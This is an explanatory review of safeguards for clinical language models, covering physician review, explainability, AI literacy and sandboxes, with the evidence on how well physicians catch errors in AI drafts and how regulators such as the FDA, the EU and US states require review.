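# Physician review and sandboxes as safeguards for language models in clinical care: what has been proposed and what has been tested

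## What are these safeguards, and which errors are they meant to stop?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Doctors have adopted these programs quickly, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use them. The programs also make mistakes, a few of which could injure a patient. Hospitals, regulators and researchers have mostly proposed four safeguards: having a physician review the output, having the system show its reasons, teaching staff how such systems fail, and keeping the model in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can do little damage. How much any of these can achieve depends on what the model is used for and how many people handle its output before it reaches a patient.

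### What the models do in a clinic

Note-writing is among the most widely adopted clinical uses of language models in the United States. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the physician corrects and approves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way in July and August 2024. An approved note becomes part of the patient's record, so other clinicians may base treatment on any mistake left in it.

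Patients also message their doctors through the portals that nearly 90% of American health systems attach to their electronic records. Message volume rose by 157% over pre-pandemic levels, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and clinicians do much of the work in the evening. A model can draft the reply, which a clinician then edits and sends, or discards. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots ran mainly in Epic's record system, often with OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

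In decision support, the physician describes a case and asks the model what to do. Wu and colleagues took their test cases from electronic consultations, in which a generalist writes to a specialist who must answer from the patient's record alone. Physicians now ask chatbots the same sort of question. Some use general-purpose models, while others use clinical products that search a medical library and write an answer from the results, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In both cases, the physician still has to decide whether to act on the answer.

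When a language model takes a history by chat, it exchanges messages directly with the patient. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which ran at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients typed their complaint to Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions based on its working list of diagnoses and summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it. It then offered possible diagnoses to raise with the doctor. The patient read all of this before the doctor did, though the doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

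In prescription renewal, a language model could take actions as well as write text. Patients already request refills through portals, and *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* suggests automating parts of the job, such as preparing the medication order for the care team. A system could also renew the drug itself, as in Utah's renewal pilot. If it renews a drug that the patient should have stopped, there may be no draft for anyone to check.

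### The errors that matter

The best-known error is the invented fact, or hallucination. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, define it as information the model generates that is absent from the input. One draft note in the Davis pilot contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Taylor and colleagues distinguish such inventions from "accidental inclusions", where the draft puts something real from the conversation in the wrong place. Another note, for example, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Both errors put false information in the record, but the misplaced fact is probably harder for the physician checking the draft to notice because it sounds familiar.

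An omission is relevant information that the model leaves out. One Davis draft lacked the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and the physician rated the potential harm 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Omissions are hard for any reviewer to catch because nothing in the text is visibly wrong, so the reviewer has to remember the visit or check the transcript. In decision support, an omission is a test or treatment that the patient needs and the model fails to recommend. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in their test. They also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so saying little does not make a model safe.

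Wrong content and omissions sometimes overlap. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers classed this as wrong content, although it would also leave a pharmacist without a record of the allergy.

A language model can also give wrong advice in fluent prose. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested physicians on drafted replies to patient portal messages. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that one message described a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that needs emergency treatment, and the draft treated it as a stomach bug. Every sentence of such a reply could be true of a child with a stomach virus, so checking the sentences one by one would not reveal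 the error. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), such errors arise because developers optimise these models to predict the next likely word, with no step that verifies facts, and the errors often come in the same confident tone as the rest of the text.

Many errors are harmless. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A safeguard should be judged mainly on how well it stops major errors. A raw count of corrections can hide this because it includes minor ones.

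### Where each safeguard should act

In a physician-in-the-loop arrangement, a physician must approve, or can stop, what the model produces before it affects a patient. Nurses or clinical officers sometimes do the same job, and "clinician" then covers them all. AHRQ describes the clinician in this role as the final filter. Clinicians can review the output at different points, and the timing affects which errors they can catch.

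In live review a clinician watches the exchange as it happens and can interrupt. Brodeur and colleagues had a board-certified internist follow every AMIE chat over a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to break in on any of four grounds:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else;
- significant distress caused by the chat;
- potential for clinical harm that the supervisor saw in the conversation;
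- a request from the patient to stop.

In live review, a physician can stop an error partway through a conversation, but each conversation requires one physician's attention. In delayed review, the model finishes its work, and a clinician approves or edits it before the patient receives any advice. Clinicians review drafted replies to patient portal messages this way. The clinician can read the finished text faster than a patient types, but can no longer steer the questions that led to it. Retrospective review happens after the decisions have taken effect, and often covers only a sample of them. It can't prevent the first patient's wrong prescription renewal, but it can reveal a pattern, so that someone corrects the system or switches it off before the error affects more patients.

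All three rest on the assumption that people check machines well. AHRQ doubts this and names two habits from older research on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, particularly under time pressure, and automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it is usually right. A reviewer's performance can be described by the catch rate, which is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects, and by harmful overrides, which are changes that make a correct output worse.

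Explainability, the second safeguard, is meant to work during the review. It requires the system to show reasons, sources or contributing factors for its output, so that the reviewer has something to check it against. This requirement responds to what AHRQ and many others call the black-box problem. A deep learning model produces its output through patterns spread over many layers of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a clinical argument. For a visit note, an explanation might be a link from each sentence to the transcript line that supports it. An invented instruction to take aspirin would then have no supporting line. Omissions would be harder to catch, because a missing sentence has no link to inspect.

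AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check their output. It is meant to prepare the physician before the model drafts anything. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues for it partly because a model's text is often indistinguishable from an expert's. A physician with this training should know to look for what a note omits and not to take good prose as evidence of good medicine. If the training works, it does so only by improving the physician's review of the output.

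The word "sandbox" has two quite different meanings. One is a technical sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the model has limited data, tools and permissions and cannot act on patients. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, built one at Johns Hopkins University, where staff can run a model on real portal messages behind the institution's firewall, cut off from the live record system. Testing there should reveal errors before any patient is exposed to them. Silent mode is similar, but the model runs on real cases as they come in, and those who treat the patient never see its output.

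A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited legal arrangement in which an authority lets a company test a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules waived. Unlike a technical sandbox, which keeps the model away from patients, a regulatory sandbox may well allow the product to treat real patients. Its safety then depends on the other safeguards the authority requires.

### Testing the model and testing the safeguard

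Suppose a hospital knows that a model errs in 5% of its drafts. That figure alone does not give the error rate after a physician's review. Write *e* for the share of drafts with an error, *c* for the catch rate, and *h* for the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share of wrong texts after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

As a made-up example, if 5% of drafts contain an error (*e*), and reviewers catch 40% of those errors (*c*) but introduce an error into 1% of correct drafts (*h*), review lowers the error rate from 5% to just under 4%. If a better model errs in only 1% of drafts and the reviewers stay the same, the error rate after review is about 1.6%, which is higher than without review. Real values of *c* and *h* could be much better than these, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. But *c* and *h* can't be learned by measuring *e*, and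 complacency would lower *c* as the model improves.

A test of a safeguard therefore needs one of two designs. The first compares results with and without the safeguard, keeping everything else the same. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* did this for a safeguard outside the four, running the same 213 prescriptions through a model with and without reference information from drug package inserts. The model made false claims, such as drug interactions absent from the insert, about 42 prescriptions without this information and 10 with it. Because the prescriptions were identical, the added information probably explains the difference.

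The other design plants errors that the safeguard should catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could calculate a catch rate directly. But they also chose how often errors appeared, and reviewers who see errors in four of 18 drafts may behave differently from reviewers who see them in one of 100.

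Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for written cases. Some used only conventional references, some used the model GPT-5.4, and some used any tool they liked. Comparing these groups measures what a model adds to a physician. Measuring what a physician adds to a model requires comparing the assisted physicians with the model alone, which the researchers also did. Even that comparison does not directly test physician review, because the participants wrote their own plans and did not have to approve or reject a finished one.

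Most clinical studies of language models do neither. They sensibly keep a safeguard in place and measure how the model performs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered the scribe safe provided that someone examined each note before submission. They based that judgement on their own audits and reports, and their belief that review is necessary does not show which errors it removes. Brodeur and colleagues had a supervisor on every chat, so they cannot say what would have happened without one. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors compare each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. That gives a good count of the model's errors, but a physician between two appointments can't be expected to check as thoroughly.

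### How far the evidence reaches

Evidence about patient safety comes in rough grades. The lowest is opinion, which includes guidelines based on expert agreement and surveys of users. Opinion can be unreliable: in a study by Biro and colleagues, 75% of the physicians rated the drafts safe to use after most of these physicians had let errors through. The next grade is the vignette study, in which clinicians judge written cases. Researchers can fix the right answer in advance and assign participants at random, but no patient is at stake and the study doesn't reproduce the conditions of a normal working day. A single-arm pilot uses the system in real care with no comparison group. It can show that the arrangement is workable and reveal unexpected problems. The top grade is a randomised trial in real care, in which researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to get the safeguard or not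 and count what happens to the patients. Without random assignment, the keenest doctors or the easiest cases may end up in one group.

Applying the ranking takes some judgement. A vignette study with planted errors is better evidence about physician review than a pilot with real patients where review was only part of the background, because only the vignette study isolates the review. The pilot is better evidence about whether patients come to harm.

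Pilots tend to be small, and many report that nothing went wrong. The rule of three, long used in drug safety, estimates how high an event's true rate could still be when no events were seen. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value close to 3/*n* for samples above about 30. This is the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where *n* is smaller and the bound is therefore higher. For example, if no events occur in 50 older patients, the upper bound for that group is 6%.

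Brodeur and colleagues completed 100 chats, and no supervisor had to stop one. The 95% upper bound on the rate of chats warranting a stop is about 3%, because at that rate a study of this size would still have no stops about one time in twenty.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that any count of zero raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked. The zero in the Boston study is a count of interruptions, not errors, because supervisors were also told to correct any mistakes or hallucinations with the patient straight after the chat. It depends on the supervisors having recognised danger when it appeared, which the study did not test. It also covers only adults with a single complaint whom triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care, and pregnancy and mental health complaints were excluded. For patients like these, lowering the upper bound on the interruption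 rate to one chat in a thousand would take about 3,000 chats without an interruption.

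## Who has proposed or required them?

Researchers, regulators, state legislatures and medical associations have all proposed or required at least one of the four safeguards. Most of them want a clinician to review the model's output, but they offer little evidence that such review catches errors. A hospital must follow a statute but can ignore a framework published in a journal, and an agency's guidance falls somewhere in between.

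### Three frameworks and one drafted reply

The researchers' proposals are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose a patient writes through the portal that her new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy and asks whether she can take half, and a language model drafts the answer.

*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical uses into four tiers by the harm an error could do. For general patient education, which is low risk, the hospital would need a written procedure, approved prompts and a person who signs off the text before it goes out. The moderate tier includes summarising records and drafting follow-up notes. Here a clinician must confirm the output before it is used in care, and staff need training in AI literacy and automation bias. For automated replies to portal messages about care plans,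 which are high risk, the hospital would need formal clinical validation of the tool, clear limits on its use, approval from several disciplines, continuous monitoring and a procedure for handling model updates.

The dizzy patient is asking about her care plan, so the high tier seems right. But a hospital could argue that a draft awaiting a doctor's edits is not an automated reply and belongs with the follow-up notes in the moderate tier. The hospital would then avoid formal validation because a doctor reviews the drafts, even though no one had checked how good that review is.

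The critical tier covers autonomous diagnosis and prescribing. Mohammad and colleagues strongly discourage both in routine care without regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, independent monitoring and a human who can override the system in real time. A system that renews prescriptions on its own would presumably belong in this tier.

In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) assume that doctors and patients will use these models regardless of the rules. They borrow harm reduction from public health, where needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without trying to end it. They propose that clinicians take mandatory training and work on a secure platform that the hospital buys and monitors. A qualified clinician would check every clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it.

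Their closest example to the blood pressure reply is a consultant who uses a model to rephrase technical findings for a portal message. They class this as potentially problematic because the model may oversimplify or change the meaning, and they ask for very careful editing for accuracy, completeness and tone. They also want hospitals to decide when to tell patients about the model, and clinicians to record which prompts and model versions they have tried.

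Moëll and Sand Aronsson cite published figures for the dangers, including hallucination rates from 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% on open-ended cases. They have no comparable figures for their proposed strategies, and they acknowledge that they inferred the strategies' effectiveness from analogies, such as needle exchange and earlier decision-support software, without testing it. This seems inconsistent with their claim that, with human review as the baseline, "we can guarantee safe deployments". Human review fails in one of their own hypothetical cases, where a rushed resident skims a discharge summary and signs it without noticing that the model has listed a discontinued drug as current.

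The third framework, in *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), sorts uses by traffic-light colour. Patient-education drafts are green and need only ordinary professional review. Drafted patient messages, such as the blood pressure reply, are yellow. Before using a tool for that reply, the hospital would have to define the tool's intended use and test it locally. A human would then review each reply, and the hospital would keep an audit trail, compare the tool's performance across patient groups and give staff a way to report errors. Red uses, such as autonomous prescribing, need formal evidence and governance first.

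Abdelqader and colleagues cite no study when they introduce the colour zones. Elsewhere, they cite an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience. This is a reason to doubt that mandatory review will be as protective as they assume for the yellow zone.

All three frameworks would require a clinician to review the draft before it reaches the patient, and they differ mainly in how much the hospital must test the tool first. Neither Moëll and Sand Aronsson nor Abdelqader and colleagues set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could satisfy both frameworks with reviewers who miss most errors, as the physicians did in the study by Biro and colleagues.

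Other proposals have a similar structure. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* has three tiers and considers whether staff could reverse a decision made using the output. Its tiers are based on a structured judgement of potential harm because no prospective trials in intensive care were available. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends starting with lower-risk, time-consuming work under mandatory clinician review, along with local validation and AI literacy training. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, a survey of health professionals, also favours risk tiers and human review, but calls for empirical tests of whether such governance works.

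### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on large multimodal models on 18 January 2024. These models can take in several kinds of data and produce output of a different kind from the input. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers, and lists answering patients' written queries among the models' uses. Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024) notes that governments have the primary responsibility for setting standards.

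Much of WHO's guidance concerns decisions made long before a doctor reviews a model's draft. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* records that WHO wants governments to provide computing power and public data sets to developers who accept ethical conditions in return. WHO also asks for independent audits, a kind of retrospective review, after a model is released and in use on a large scale. It warns of automation bias, so it does not treat a clinician's presence as sufficient protection. Its recommendations do not bind governments or hospitals.

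### The FDA's test of whether a clinician can check the reasoning

In the United States, software for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that FDA had issued on 6 January. To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria:

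- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

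The fourth criterion combines two of the safeguards, a clinician who reviews the output and software that explains it. FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients and specify what information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should flag problems such as missing or unexpected data. Developers may take another approach if the clinician can still review the basis of the software's recommendation.

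It may be hard for a language model to meet this standard. Its developer can describe the training data in general terms and link an answer to a guideline, but the link does not prove that the answer came from the guideline. The criterion also covers only whether the software makes review possible, and does not oblige any clinician to carry it out. FDA's recommendations, which the agency says it based on its experience evaluating such software, do not include measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

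FDA considers whether clinicians have time for review, at least in emergencies. In its view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, FDA has removed most of the language under which such software automatically failed the third criterion, and now weighs both urgency and the level of automation under the fourth. A portal reply is not usually an emergency, but a doctor with a full inbox may still have little time to review it.

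FDA's 2026 guidance more explicitly permits software to offer just one option than the 2022 version did, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Under the new version, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

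In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte interprets the January changes as letting more products reach the market without prior FDA review. The clinician's check is a more important safeguard for those products because no regulator will have examined the model first.

The blood pressure draft could plausibly meet all four criteria if it goes to the doctor with the relevant parts of the record and the guideline attached. If the model sent the same advice directly to the patient, the software would meet the definition of a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. Under separate policies, FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce the rules for patient-facing software.

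### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight, transparency, AI literacy and regulatory sandboxes. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and requires the instructions to state their accuracy and known risks. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

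These articles go further than FDA's fourth criterion because they require someone to be in charge of oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* gives healthcare as an example of high-risk use, while *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* says that the class may include clinical decision support, depending on its intended use and setting. The second, more cautious reading fits the Act better. A tool that drafts portal replies may or may not be high-risk, depending partly on whether it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

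The literacy duty in article 4 was broader. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that developed or used any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Article 57 told each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox. A developer who in good faith follows the sandbox plan agreed with the authority avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others.

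The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by other European safety laws, which included medical devices in the 2024 text. In its 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission also sought to replace the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments to encourage literacy, so a hospital would need to check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

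### State laws that depend on human review

California's Assembly Bill 3030 has been in force since 1 January 2025. A hospital, clinic or physician's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages about appointments or bills and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

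In effect, the law lets review replace disclosure. The reply to the dizzy patient would need the notice only if it went out unreviewed. The statute does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a quick skim might well be enough. If the doctor missed an error, the patient would have no warning that a model had written the text.

Under Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations, but they must both review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Illinois passed a stricter law for psychotherapy in August 2025. It bars AI from conducting therapy with clients and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

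### The medical associations

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the technology assists a doctor. In principles published in November 2023, it called for a qualified human to intervene at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences, with the physician stepping in earlier when the potential harm is greater. In June 2025, the AMA adopted a policy favouring explanations that a physician can interpret and act on.

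The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement physicians' decision-making, not replace it. The ACP also asked for transparency about the use of AI and for training at every level of medical education.

Both associations represent physicians, who have an interest in keeping the final decision. They may still be right that a physician should have it, but their endorsement is weak evidence that physicians catch the models' errors. Doctors also disagree about the arrangement. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

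### Demands, legal force and evidence

The table's last column covers only evidence that the safeguard works. It omits evidence that models make mistakes, which several proposers cite at length.

| Proposer | Safeguard | Binding? | Evidence cited for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | Clinician review, AI literacy and validation, increasing with risk | No | Argument in a comment article |
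| Moëll and Sand Aronsson | Clinician review, mandatory training, secure platforms | No | Analogies only; no direct test |
| Abdelqader and colleagues | Human review, local validation, audit trails and error reporting for patient messages | No | None where they set out the scheme |
| *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* | Human oversight matched to risk and reversibility | No | Structured judgement, in the absence of trials |
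| WHO | Government standards, independent audits after release | No | Expert judgement |
| FDA | Software that lets a clinician review the basis of a recommendation | The guidance is not; the four criteria are law | FDA's experience of evaluating software |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight, transparency, AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes | Yes, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | None in the articles |
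| California, AB 3030 | Review by a licensed or certified provider, or else disclosure | Yes | None in the statute |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Practitioner review and disclosure | Yes | None in the provision |
| Illinois, 2025 therapy law | Professional approval of AI-generated treatment plans | Yes | None in the provision |
| AMA | Physician intervention points, explainability | No | Professional judgement |
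| ACP | Physician decision-making, transparency, training | No | Professional judgement |

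## Do clinicians catch errors in drafts they are asked to approve?

The most direct experiment on this question was a small simulation in which physicians edited drafted replies to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. Researchers have often counted errors in visit notes drafted by AI scribes, but hardly ever in the final notes that doctors sign.

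### From the patient's message to the approved reply

The patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy sends a message to her doctor's in-basket, the part of the electronic record where messages wait for an answer. The record system passes the message to the model with the hospital's instructions. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, the system sometimes adds material from the patient's record, such as the latest assessment. If it leaves out her recent blood pressure readings, the model can't take them into account. The hospital could catch this kind of error early by checking what the system sends.

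The doctor can catch an error in the model's draft when deciding whether to use it or write a reply from scratch, and again when editing it. While editing, the doctor has to check the draft against the patient's message and record, and also look for omissions, such as a warning to a dizzy patient to come in at once if she faints. After the doctor sends the reply, an error will be found only if the patient questions the advice or somebody audits the message.

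Clinicians do seem to filter out some bad drafts when they choose which ones to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, down from 0.69. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler mistakes in clinical reasoning. The lower total fits the first expectation but is little evidence for or against the second, because the checker also counted faults such as a lack of empathy or a message that was too short. Clinicians may also have corrected some of the remaining errors before sending.

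### Planted errors in drafted replies

In the 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each had four planted errors to correct. Together they missed at least 52 of 80, or 65%. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the catch rate in this experiment at about a quarter to a third, both for omissions and for objectively wrong statements.

The figure is imprecise because so few physicians took part. If seven of 20 people catch an error, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 18% to 57%. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply. But even if physicians caught 57% of such errors, more than 40% would remain in the messages patients receive.

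This result should stay relevant longer than most in this field. The researchers planted the errors, so the catch rate measures how well the physicians spot them, which a newer model would not improve. Newer models might make different errors, though, and if they make fewer crude ones, the rest could be harder to spot.

Fox and colleagues gathered the other published figures they could find on how well people detect such errors. Bedi and colleagues (2026) measured how many omissions clinicians found with the source document beside them. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on text with missing words. Two physicians also took MEDEC, a test in which each clinical text contains one error or none.

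| Task | Reviewers | Result | Difference from approving a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing replies with planted errors (Biro and colleagues) | 20 primary care physicians | About 25–33% of errors caught | Simulated messages |
| Finding omissions with the source at hand (Bedi and colleagues) | Clinicians | 50.4% of omissions found | Fox and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound |
| Finding missing words (Shen and colleagues) | 12 radiologists | 42–92% found, with a mean of 61.8% | The surrounding text reveals the gap |
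| Deciding whether a text contains an error (MEDEC) | Two physicians | 81% and 69% of decisions correct | Correct decisions include passing error-free texts |

Reviewers caught a larger share of errors when they had more to go on, such as a source document or a sentence that no longer made sense. This plausibly explains the higher catch rates, but the reviewers and tasks differed too much between studies to prove it. The MEDEC figures are not catch rates because they also count error-free texts that physicians correctly approved.

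### What physicians kept from GPT-4's drafts

The best-known figure for dangerous drafts comes from *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each physician handled 26 cases in each stage.

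In 11 of 156 survey responses (7.1%), physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one response they judged that it posed a risk of death. AHRQ incorrectly cites the 7.1% as a share of drafts rather than responses. Two physicians rated each of 56 drafts and one physician rated each of the other 44, so the 11 responses could refer to anywhere from six to 11 drafts. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it, and few got the biomedical facts wrong.

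The 7.1% describes the drafts before anyone edited them, though it is sometimes read as a measure of what reaches patients. It would also leave out any dangerous draft that looked safe to every physician who rated it.

Chen and colleagues learned more about review by comparing the texts. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as patient education or an instruction to come in urgently. The content of the edited replies differed significantly from that of the physicians' own replies (*p* < 0.0001) but not from that of the drafts (*p* = 0.81). Agreement between physicians was also higher for the edited replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.10 for their own replies (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

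Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. They worry that physicians adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. Part of this could have a more innocent explanation. A busy oncologist whose own reply would be 34 words may be glad to send a fuller answer, and six people who start from the same draft will end up with similar replies even if they all check it carefully, because a good draft should need few changes.

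But the drafts also left out some important things. GPT-4 was less likely than the physicians to tell a patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, and less likely to say what the doctor would do next. If the edited replies had the same gaps, some patients in a real clinic would not get an instruction that their doctor would have given without the model. An ordinary accuracy check would miss this kind of omission.

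Newer drafts look better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 real patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems managed by the hospital averaged 4.27 (GPT-4.1) and 4.39 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the clinicians thought these would need less editing. Cao and colleagues did not measure whether clinicians caught errors, and they say they have not established clinical safety. Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but they may also make reviewers more complacent.

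### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

Many studies of reply drafts report edit distance, the number of changes that turn the draft into the message the clinician sends. It's easy to calculate from the hospital's own records, but it can be badly misleading about safety.

The size of a doctor's edit doesn't show whether the doctor caught an error. Suppose the draft tells the dizzy patient that she can halve her tablet, which is wrong in her case. One doctor might rewrite the greeting and cut two sentences about salt but leave the advice unchanged, while another might fix the only dangerous error just by changing "can" to "should not".

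The finding from live pilots that nearly all drafts need edits therefore doesn't settle whether clinicians catch errors. Much of the editing may be trimming. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large patient portal study, presented in July 2026, in which the drafts introduced errors and extraneous details that physicians then had to deal with. Clinicians clearly find things to fix, but learning what they miss requires rereading the sent messages for remaining errors.

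### Visit notes before and after the signature

Visit notes should be easier to check than replies, because the physician was present at the visit. Measuring the effect of that check requires counting the errors in both the draft and the signed note.

Estimates of how often drafts contain errors vary widely. AHRQ cites a study that found errors in 70% of scribe notes. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate 356 of their own drafts. The physicians reported an omission in 18% of them, a hallucination in 11.5% and misplaced information in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, at least one error carried a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it.

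*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count of errors in AI-drafted notes, and comes from the same team that studied automated judges. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each error it had rated important, with a third breaking ties. At least one important error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. The share was 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented.

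A physician author upheld 20 of 21 of these errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all the rejected candidates in their samples, 13 in total, to be real errors, which suggests that the count leaves some out. In a sample of the notes, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% when the AI reviewers applied a strict standard to 97% when they applied a lenient one. A hospital can't compare two published error rates without knowing how each team decided what to count.

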